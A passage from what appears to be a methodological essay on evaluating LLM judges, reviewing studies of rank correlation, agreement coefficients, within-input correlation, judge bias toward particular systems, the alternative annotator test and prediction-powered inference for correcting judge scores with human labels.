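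Running a judge twice on the same outputs is the extreme case of this problem, because the two runs share everything except noise. Norman and colleagues, whose two highly repeatable but position-biased judges came up earlier, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and measured both properties on 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat consistency, at 0.992. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent (0.977), but its agreement was 0.841.

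These judges chose between two answers and did not produce lists of scores, so the study provides no direct evidence about τ. Only two of the 16 judges combined a consistency above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10, so consistency and bias don't always go together. The second of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a middling JudgeBench agreement of 0.578. All the judges ran at temperature 0, so high consistency is expected anyway.

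### Offsets that leave the ranks alone

Constant offsets also don't affect rank correlation, so a judge that scores everything too high or too low by the same amount can still get a high τ.

*Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example with real LLM judges. (Rahmani and colleagues' study of search relevance is a different paper with the same main title.) Nine models answered 400 trivia questions. Human markers and thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked each answer correct or incorrect. The paper reports that judges with over 90% agreement with the human markers could still give a model a score more than ten points away from the human one.

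If a judge agrees with people on 90% of one model's answers, its score for that model can be off by at most ten points, and it is off by that much only if all its mistakes go in the same direction. Gaps above ten points presumably arise because the reported agreement is an average over the nine models. Even so, percent agreement counts mistakes but ignores their direction, and mistakes in the same direction add up.

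Some of these judges still ranked the models very well. Mistral 7B had a chance-corrected agreement of only 66, compared with 96 for the human markers, and the text-matching rule that looks for a reference answer inside the response had 64. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at ρ = 0.98 and 0.99, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order. Such a judge is good enough for a leaderboard, but not for deciding whether a model answers 80% of questions correctly.

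The strict-teacher explanation works only if the judge is equally strict with every model. Gemma 2B, the judge with the lowest chance-corrected agreement, scored some models higher than humans did and others far lower. Cross-model τ would not reveal this fault either.

For example, suppose that L1, the best simulated judge, gives M0 three extra points on every item for its style. M1 is truly half a point better, but the judge now scores it 2.5 points worse. Cross-model τ is still 0.79. The expected t is about −9.7, so a developer who knows that M1 is better will see that something is wrong. If M1 gets the extra points instead, the expected t is about 13.6 and the judge looks very good, so the t-test can expose favouritism only when the favoured model is the one known to be worse.

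### Metrics that never see the translation

Even when the labels are true, a judge that scores by input length will agree somewhat with people about quality if long inputs are harder and the models do worse on them.

This problem has occurred in machine translation research. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition that compares automatic metrics by how well they match human ratings of translations. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced "sentinel" metrics, which are given too little information to judge a translation properly and should therefore rank low. One was trained on human ratings from earlier years to predict a translation's score from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a given text the same score.

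*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) tested the sentinels on the English-to-German data from the 2024 competition. When all translations of all texts were pooled, the source-only sentinel's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.262 with the human ratings. The sentinel ranked thirteenth of 26 metrics, ahead of BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149), which do compare the translation with a human one.

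This correlation could come from differences between types of text. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), the competition's report, gives average error scores from human raters for 19 sets of English-to-German translations, including two by people. In 18 of the sets, the texts taken from speech had the highest error scores. GPT-4's translations, for instance, averaged 3.60 on speech and 0.69 on literary texts. A metric could predict a good part of this variation just by detecting transcribed speech in the source, without using the translations.

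The usual remedy is to compare only translations of the same text. The source-only sentinel gives them all the same score, so its correlation within texts is 0.000. Dilanni and Deutsch also added a random amount to the human ratings, different for each text but the same for all its translations. Of the four statistics they tried, only the pooled correlation got worse. These per-text shifts are the same kind of bias as in the simulation's weak sets.

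The 2024 competition dropped Pearson correlation altogether. For single texts, Freitag and colleagues used pairwise accuracy, a relative of Kendall's τ. It is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that a metric orders as the human raters did, with credit for correctly predicted ties. They also entered the sentinels in the official ranking, where the source-only one finished in the bottom group. The 2025 competition kept this approach (Lavie et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Large LLMs did well at ranking whole translation systems that year, but older metrics that use a human reference translation beat them on single texts.

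Pairwise accuracy gives a metric credit for tying pairs that the human raters also tied. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that the raters tied, which was 0.429 in the English-to-German data. BLEU scored 0.431, barely more than this metric that can't distinguish any two translations.

### Choosing the best of four answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same problem when an LLM judge picks the best of several answers to a prompt. Developers often use judges this way, and only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter for the choice. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The data came with reference scores, which Landesberg treats as the standard while noting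 that they only approximate true quality.

Over all 20,000 answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But when Landesberg used GPT-5's scores to pick one of four answers to each prompt, the picks achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over random picking, where 100% would mean always picking the best answer. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking.

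Most of the agreement was about prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. These figures are enough to split the overall correlation into two parts:

overall r = r between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the second part comes to 0.06 of the total 0.47. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help with choosing between answers to the same prompt.

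Ties made GPT-5 even less accurate at ordering answers to the same prompt. It could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. When neither GPT-5 nor the reference scores tied, GPT-5 ordered the pair correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting its ties as coin flips lowers this to 55.2%.

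In one test, having the judge compare answers directly recovered some of the missing information. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. The share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer raised both shares. In smaller tests where the judge compared every pair among four answers, comparing did worse than scoring. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain by comparing and 26.2% by scoring on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts.

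The choice of answers also affects the overall correlation. Three of the four answers to each prompt came from the same Llama model, two of them with identical instructions, so the differences between them were often subtle. Adding a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

Rescaling a judge's scores can raise its correlation with the reference scores without improving its choices. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better, using a method that never reverses the order of two scores. The overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain that the judges captured hardly changed.

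Before this adjustment, the five judges had the following results on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg stresses that the overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But ranking the five judges by overall correlation also gives exactly their order of usefulness, and ranking them by within-prompt correlation does not quite do so. Five judges are too few to prefer the overall correlation for that reason. Still, the table suggests that it may be a tolerable guide to which judge to use if all the judges score the same answers, even though it may be a poor guide to how well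 a judge will choose.

### What correlating within each input leaves unsolved

The effect of pooling on a metric's correlation varies widely between metrics. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports Spearman correlations with human ratings for English-to-German translations from the 2023 WMT competition. For XCOMET-XL, a neural metric, the correlation fell from 0.71 with all translations pooled to 0.46 within source texts. For BLEU, it rose from 0.19 to 0.30. XCOMET-XL's lead over BLEU therefore shrank from 0.52 to 0.16.

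On English-to-Chinese translations from the same competition, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found smaller changes. The correlation for CometKiwi, a neural metric that uses no reference translation, fell from 0.635 to 0.551 when computed within source texts, and BERTScore's fell from 0.474 to 0.470. CometKiwi's correlation was lowest, at 0.396, within the output of a single translation system, which is how a developer computes judge-truth τ for one model. Differences between inputs therefore do not always inflate a correlation more than differences between systems do.

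Comparing outputs within each input exposes judges that ignore the output, but not judges that ignore the input. Another WMT sentinel is given only the translation, so it can reward fluent German but can't measure whether the German preserves the meaning of the English. In Dilanni and Deutsch's analysis, its average correlation within texts was 0.298, eleventh of the 26 metrics, and it ranked sixth on pairwise accuracy.

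They propose a statistic that ranks this sentinel lower. For every pair of translations of the same text, it takes the difference in scores, then computes one Pearson correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones across all texts. The translation-only sentinel drops to sixteenth, probably because large errors count for more and human raters don't weight fluency errors heavily. However, the statistic is sensitive to outliers, a problem that pairwise accuracy largely avoids.

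When a developer has only two models, as in the IBM experiment, correlating within inputs adds nothing to the ordering rate. Each item has only one pair of outputs, so its τ is 1 if the judge scores the better model higher and −1 if it scores it lower. Without ties, the average τ over all items is twice the ordering rate minus 1. The input-length judge would score 0, as it should, but the average τ depends on the distance between the models just as the ordering rate does.

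## What do these statistics show about real judges with human labels?

Researchers who study real judges compare them with people, using both kinds of statistic. The rank correlations in the studies below mostly compare a judge's scores with human ones, a judge's ranking of whole systems with a human ranking, or one judge's ranking with another's. None of these is cross-model τ, which compares one judge's scores for two models, so they can't directly confirm the way Amram and colleagues use τ. (A system is any model or pipeline whose outputs the judge scores.)

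### Ranking whole systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of judges as rankers, used 48 judges to score the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions. Eight of the judges were reward models, which are trained to output a quality score directly. The other forty came from ten general-purpose LLMs, each used in four ways: scoring from 0 to 100, choosing a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", comparing the answer with one from GPT-4, and estimating the probability that the answer was good. Gera and colleagues ranked the systems by each judge's scores and computed τ between that ranking and one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

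The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels, reached a τ of 0.83, so it put about 8% or 9% of system pairs in the wrong order. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as LLMs many times their size. The method used to get a score from an LLM mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM.

A judge's accuracy on single responses did not determine how well it ranked systems. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses, and found that the judges with the highest scores there were not always the best at ranking systems. A ranking depends on which systems the errors favour as well as how many errors there are. Suppose one system truly beats another in 60% of comparisons. If a judge reverses 30% of its verdicts at random, the better system's win rate falls to 54%, and it still ranks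 first. If a judge errs in only 15% of comparisons, but always in favour of the weaker system, the better system's win rate falls to 45%, and the order is reversed.

Compared with people, the judges favoured some systems and underrated others. Most overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th, had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose favouritism varied more from system to system tended to have a lower τ (r = −0.56).

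Many judges also exaggerated real differences. Where people preferred the stronger system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to have a higher τ (r = 0.55). They will also tend to get smaller p-values, so a small p-value may be a little more informative with real judges than in the IBM simulation, where every judge had the same expected gap.

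The comparison with RewardBench has weaknesses. The prompts differed, and some reward models may have been tuned to do well on RewardBench. The human votes also came from different conversations than the ones the judges scored.

### A newer and less reassuring result

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided that last problem by having judges and people assess the same answers. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, in which a user sees two anonymous answers and votes for one. The battles covered 33 pairs drawn from nine systems. Five recent judges assessed each battle twice, once with the answers in each order, and if a judge changed its preference, its verdict was recorded as a tie.

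Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median τ between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The table also shows how the judges did on the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes had a statistically significant winner. κ is Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between a judge's verdicts and the human votes, corrected for chance.

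| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Significant results, out of 23 | Of these, same winner as humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means two pairs are in the wrong order, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means fifteen. A judge with low agreement on single battles (κ) could still rank the systems well, as in JuStRank. But here the judges with higher κ also had equal or higher τ, so a developer could have chosen well among these five by comparing κ.

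The last two columns amount to a trial of the t-test on real judges. Each of the 23 pairs has a known winner, and the judge succeeds if it finds that winner with a significant difference. The successes fall from 22 for the best judges to 7 for the worst, in nearly the same order as τ. This is a much better showing than the test made in the simulation. Han and Kim used many pairs of systems instead of one, and their judges had preferences among systems, which the simulated judges could not have. GPT-6 Luna reached significance on 14 pairs and was wrong on half of them. (The two measures come from the same verdicts and votes, so some agreement between them is to be expected.)

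GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 points higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. Those three systems ranked last among the human voters, so this preference probably explains much of its low τ. Too little data was not the main cause of its errors, because on 16 of 23 pairs it did not settle on the human winner with up to 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while some pairs required more than 25 human votes.

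Checking one judge against another removed only some of the wrong conclusions. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one, so requiring them to agree did not remove it. Requiring Haiku and GPT-6 Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

The two studies' τ values may differ more because of the systems than because of the judges. Gera and colleagues' 63 systems included old and small models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which are easy to place below the best ones, while Han and Kim's nine were all prominent models from 2025. τ over systems rises when the systems vary more in quality, just as τ over items rises when the items do. τ is also coarse with only nine systems. For every judge, the observed τ was within the range that purely random errors could have produced, so τ alone could not reveal the preferences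 that appeared in the breakdown by provider.

Other features of the design limit what can be concluded from the low scores. Each battle had only one user's vote, which lowers κ even for an excellent judge, and voters may reward style over correctness. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

Two studies of legal writing found stable rankings but weaker agreement on single answers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators all ranked three experimental settings in the same order, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (ρ between 0.16 and 0.33). Three settings have only six possible orders, so agreement on the order is modest evidence. The weak correlations are also hard to interpret, because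 the annotators barely agreed with each other on comprehensiveness (Krippendorff's α of 0.09, compared with 0.41 among the judges).

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports a ρ of 0.76 between its judge and the average human grade on 30 solutions written by people, but 0.49 on 15 written by LLMs. With only 15 solutions, the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the drop may be due to chance. Replacing the judge changed how strict the grades were but not the order of the systems, so the judges agree on the ranking, though it could still be wrong.

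### Agreement coefficients on skewed scores

A developer needs a measure of agreement to check whether a judge gives the right scores as well as the right order. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) looked for one at Bloomberg, whose legal research products retrieve and summarise documents. They had six judges rate the relevance of passages to legal queries from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with human ones.

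| Judge | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's α | Gwet's AC2 (quadratic) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus2-7B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o came first on every measure, so the choice of statistic did not affect which judge ranked first, but it did affect which ranked second. LLaMA2-70B had the second-highest τ but the lowest exact agreement, which suggests that it ordered passages well but used the scale differently from people. It might be suitable for sorting search results but not for counting how many passages deserve a 4.

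Pradhan and colleagues recommend rank correlation together with Gwet's AC2, and warn against Krippendorff's α when most ratings fall into one category. Both coefficients have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose that a judge and a person each call 95 of 100 passages relevant, but pick different passages as the five irrelevant ones. They agree on 90. For α, chance agreement is about 0.90 as well, because two raters who say "relevant" 95% of the time will usually agree by luck, and α comes out at −0.05. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at only 0.095 here, and the coefficient is 0.89. (The paper's appendix describes AC2's denominator as one that also shrinks when ratings are skewed. In Gwet's definition, the shrinking quantity is the chance agreement, so the denominator stays large.)

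The higher figure is not obviously the better measure, because the judge in this example found none of the passages that the person considered irrelevant. A judge that called everything relevant would agree with the person on 95 passages and get an AC2 of 0.95, while α would be about −0.02 and τ would be undefined. If the rare category is the important one, as with hallucinations, AC2 can be high even when the judge is useless.

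The Bloomberg results don't show α failing in the way the warning describes, either. Pradhan and colleagues report strongly skewed ratings for qualities of the final answers, such as hallucination, but they compared the judges on passage relevance, where GPT-4o's α was a respectable 0.70.

They used a different method to compare two retrieval systems. GPT-4o assessed both systems' answers to 117 queries ten times each, and they took the majority vote as each result. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a rank-based alternative to the paired t-test. It ranks the differences between the two systems by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. Because they tested several qualities at once, they adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings.

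The newer system, which used GPT-4 to write its answers, was significantly better on relevance, completeness (adjusted p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸) and correctness. The older one was better on readability and on one kind of hallucination. Repeating each judgment ten times reduces noise, but it doesn't remove any bias GPT-4o has towards the style of a related model, because all ten runs would share it.

### Disagreement behind a high τ

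In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested whether LLM labels lead to the same significant findings about search systems as human labels. They used data from five years of a competition in which systems rank passages for a set of queries. Each year, people had labelled the relevant passages for 43 to 82 queries, and GPT-4 had labelled them for 146 to 618 other queries. They scored every system with each set of labels and compared the two rankings.

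They also computed τ_AP, a version of τ in which mistakes near the top of the ranking count more. Then they ran a Wilcoxon test on every pair of systems. The last two columns of the table give the share of pairs that differed significantly under the GPT-4 labels but not under the human labels. These results use NDCG, a common score for how close to the top a system puts the relevant passages.

| Year | τ | τ_AP | Extra significant pairs, all queries | Extra significant pairs, equal numbers of queries |
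|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 67% | 42% |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 54% | 37% |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 72% | 36% |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 74% | 45% |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 94% | 67% |

τ was high every year, and in 2023 it was the second highest of the five, yet the GPT-4 labels found a significant difference in 94% of the pairs that people's labels left undecided. Much of this came from sample size, since GPT-4 had labelled several times as many queries. When Otero and colleagues drew equal numbers of queries, the share fell to between 36% and 67%.

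They call these pairs false positives, which is too strong. A test on 43 queries misses many real differences, so a pair that the human labels left undecided may well differ. The two sets of queries also did not overlap. Two sets of human labels on different queries would also disagree about significance, and without measuring how much, we can't tell how much of the disagreement here comes from GPT-4.

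The evidence about the top systems is also mixed. τ_AP was lower than τ in every year, and the gap was larger when systems were scored by average precision, another common measure. Rank-biased overlap, which Otero and colleagues set to concentrate on the first three or four places, was 0.93 in 2019 and 0.97 in 2021 but only 0.54 in 2020. GPT-4's labels therefore identified the top systems very well in some years, but not reliably. The overall τ did not indicate which years those were, since it was lowest in 2019 and highest in 2020.

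### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

The last two studies used an LLM to measure the quality of systems, and their Wilcoxon tests had the null hypothesis that two systems are equally good. Amram and colleagues ran the same kind of test but interpreted the p-value as a measure of the judge's quality, although testing a judge properly requires a null hypothesis about the judge.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a test, and it uses the paired t-test. It asks whether an LLM agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. A developer needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, between 50 and 100 items that they have labelled. The steps are:

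1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how closely that annotator's label matches the labels of the others, and how closely the LLM's label matches them.
2. Give the LLM a win on each item where it matches at least as well as the annotator, and give the annotator a win where the annotator matches at least as well as the LLM. On a tie, both win.
3. Test whether the annotator's share of wins exceeds the LLM's by less than a margin ε.
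4. Repeat this for each annotator, and count the share of annotators for whom the test succeeds. This share is the winning rate, and the LLM passes if it is at least 0.5.

For each annotator the statistic is

t = (d − ε) ÷ (s / √n)

where d is the annotator's share of wins minus the LLM's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and a large negative t favours the LLM. The margin reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

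Suppose that on 100 items the LLM matches the others better on 25, an expert matches them better on 35, and they tie on 40. Counting ties as wins for both, the expert wins 75% of the time and the LLM 65%, so d is 0.10. With a margin of 0.2, t is −1.3 and the p-value is 0.10, which is too high for the LLM to pass. With 300 items in the same proportions, t is −2.3 and the p-value is 0.013, so the LLM passes despite doing somewhat worse than the expert. If d were 0.25, t would be positive, and adding items would only make the failure clearer. In the IBM t-test, by contrast, a bad judge passes once it has scored enough items.

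Running a test for each annotator raises the chance that some succeed by luck, and the tests are not independent because they share labels. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for dependence. With three annotators, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, at most 5% of the accepted wins should then be false.

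The winning rate is a poor way to compare two judges that have both taken the test. It treats narrow and wide wins alike, it changes with ε, and with three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It also tends to rise with the number of items, for the same reason that p-values fall. Calderon and colleagues instead compare judges by the average advantage probability, which is the LLM's share of wins averaged over the annotators. More items make this figure more precise but don't tend to raise or lower it. Their method started from a test of means but separates the decision from the measurement, much as critics of p-values recommend.

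On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs tested passed with some prompt. But with plain prompts, all six failed on MT-Bench, where experts compare conversations with different LLMs, and on SummEval's summary ratings. These are two of the tasks closest to what an LLM judge usually does. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval.

SummEval also exposed a weakness in the average advantage probability. On most datasets, it ranked the LLMs much as accuracy or correlation did. On SummEval, the ranking was nearly upside down:

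| LLM | Pearson's r with annotators | Average advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral v3 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Kendall's τ between the two columns is −0.47. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. When most summaries deserve the same score, a judge that nearly always gives that score will be close to the annotators on most items, even if its scores don't separate worse summaries from better ones. AC2 has the same weakness, unlike a correlation. They offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels.

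The test also treats the annotators' labels as the standard. The best possible score provably goes to a judge that always gives the majority label, or the average for numerical ratings. A judge that noticed an error the annotators had missed would score lower for it.

### Why good agreement can make false findings more likely

A judge that passes such a test may still be unsafe to use for comparing systems. Arawjo shows this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges and checked them against human scores on 30 essays per topic. Quadratic-weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.66, a level conventionally called "substantial" agreement. But a rank test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between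 topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

Those shifts are too small to do much to κ, but a test of averages is designed to detect small shifts. A short calculation shows why the risk of a false finding peaked at "almost perfect" agreement in Arawjo's simulations. Take two equally good systems with n different answers each, and measure everything in standard deviations of the true scores. Suppose the judge adds 0.15 to one system's scores and takes 0.15 from the other's, a total favouritism b of 0.3. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones within each system, then

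expected t = b × √(n/2) × r

so t grows as the judge gets better at telling answers apart. With 100 answers per system and a two-sided test at 0.05:

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | r | Quadratic-weighted κ | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 56% |

Even without noise, κ is only 0.989, so it can be higher only if the favouritism is smaller. This fits the simulations, where the risk returned to normal only above 0.99. Pearson's r is even less useful as a warning, because such a shift barely changes it, and in the simulations with continuous scores the risk rose steadily with r. For pass/fail verdicts, higher Cohen's κ did mean lower risk, but about 37% of tests could still produce false findings at a κ of 0.81.

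More data makes false findings more likely. With 1,000 answers per system, even the noisiest judge in the table would produce one about half the time.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. People label a random sample of the items, and the judge scores all of them. The labelled items reveal how the judge errs, and the method uses this to correct its scores on the rest. For the gap between two systems:

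corrected gap = human gap on labelled items + λ × (judge's gap on unlabelled items − judge's gap on labelled items)

Suppose there are 1,000 items and people label both systems' outputs on 50 of them. On those 50, the human labels give a gap of 0.05 between the systems and the judge's scores give a gap of 0.35. On the other 950, the judge's scores give a gap of 0.30. With λ = 1, the corrected gap is 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.35 = 0. The judge's bias toward one system is in both of its terms, so it cancels without anyone having to identify its cause, such as a preference for long answers.

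The weight λ controls how much the formula relies on the judge. When λ is 0, the formula uses only the human labels. The usual method estimates the best weight from the labelled items, which works badly when there are only a few dozen. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, makes the estimate more stable by resampling the labelled items and checking how often the judge appears informative. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in λ.

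One could simply subtract the judge's estimated bias and run an ordinary t-test on all 1,000 items, but the result would be overconfident. The estimate of the bias rests on 50 labels and has its own error, which PPI includes in the standard error. The judge's contribution is therefore limited. If ρ is the correlation between the judge and the human labels, then

effective human labels = labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ items))

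In the essay example, ρ² was 0.42, and 30 labels per topic were worth about 47. Scoring more essays could not have raised this above 52, however many were added. An uncorrected test has no such limit, so a large sample can make a bad judge look convincing.

Correlation therefore measures a judge's worth in a precise sense, since it determines how much human labelling the judge saves. The right correlation depends on the test. For a paired t-test, we take the difference between the two systems' scores on each item, once using the judge's scores and once using people's, and compute Pearson's r between the two sets of differences. Taking differences removes effects that a prompt has on both systems' scores, so the judge and people agreeing on which prompts score higher can't inflate the correlation.

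Rank tests need an extra step because PPI corrects averages of separate items, whereas an item's rank depends on all the other items. A rank within 50 labelled items therefore means something different from a rank within 1,000. Arawjo solves this by restating each test in terms of a probability that any sample can estimate. For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, it is the probability that the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive. The five differences in the t-test example near the beginning were 1, 2, −2, 1 and 3. They form 15 pairs, counting each difference paired with itself. Eleven pairs have a positive average and one has an average of zero, which counts as half, so the estimate is 11.5/15, or 0.77, where 0.5 would mean no difference. PPI then corrects this probability in the same way as it corrected the gap.

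The table shows how often four tests found a difference where there was none. An accurate test would do so 5% of the time.

| Test | Simulated judges, raw scores | Simulated judges, corrected | Real judges, raw scores | Real judges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 15.4% | 5.3% | 78.8% | 5.3% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| Mann–Whitney | 15.4% | 4.9% | 63.7% | 5.2% |
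| Kruskal–Wallis | 15.6% | 5.2% | 88.7% | 5.6% |

On raw scores, the rank tests were no better than the t-test at avoiding false positives. Ranks protect against outliers and uneven scales, but not against a judge that favours one system, because that system's answers also rank higher. The very high false-positive rates for real judges come from a deliberately harsh set-up in which a different judge scored each group, so they don't estimate how often published findings are false.

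A developer could also avoid false findings by using the human labels alone. In 300 repetitions of the essay study, each with a different random sample of 30 essays per topic, the human labels alone led to a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as the corrected judge. Adding the judge makes real differences easier to detect. In simulations with a fairly small true difference (0.3 standard deviations), the corrected paired t-test found it 48% of the time, compared with 23% for the human labels alone.

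These results depend on choosing the items for human labeling at random. If people label only the easy or the suspicious items, the judge's errors on them may not match its errors on the rest. In simulations of this problem, the corrected paired t-test still averaged 5.4% false findings, but its worst case was 22%. The worst case for the Friedman test, a rank test for three or more systems, was 59%. Any bias in the human labels also carries over into the corrected results. The correction also requires human labels, which Amram and colleagues hoped to avoid by using cross-model τ.

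## How should the statistic and its passing mark be chosen for a given judge?

Amram and colleagues propose a cross-model τ of about 0.70 as the passing mark for a good judge. Only L1, L2 and L3 of the ten meet it at distance 1. Other developers can't adopt this mark as is, because it depends on how much the 100 simulated items varied in quality and on the simulated scores being unrounded.

### The same judge on more similar items

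With a true-score variance of 10 instead of the fitted 40, L1's τ falls from 0.79 to 0.63. For two well-judged items, the common variance falls from 80 to 20, while the noise and the real changes between M0 and M1 stay the same. The total variances are then 22 and 23.5, so r falls from 0.967 to 20 / √(22 × 23.5) = 0.880, and it falls by more for the other pairs.

| Items in the pair | Number of pairs | τ, variance 40 | r, variance 10 | τ, variance 10 |
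|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both well judged | 4,186 | 0.84 | 0.880 | 0.68 |
| One well, one badly judged | 736 | 0.55 | 0.473 | 0.31 |
| Both badly judged | 28 | 0.42 | 0.283 | 0.18 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 0.79 | | 0.63 |

The best of the ten judges now fails. A wider spread can instead let a poor judge pass. If the true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 30, their variance would be 75, and L5 would pass even though it judges 40 of the 100 items badly.

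| Judge | Variance 10 | Variance 40 | Variance 75 |
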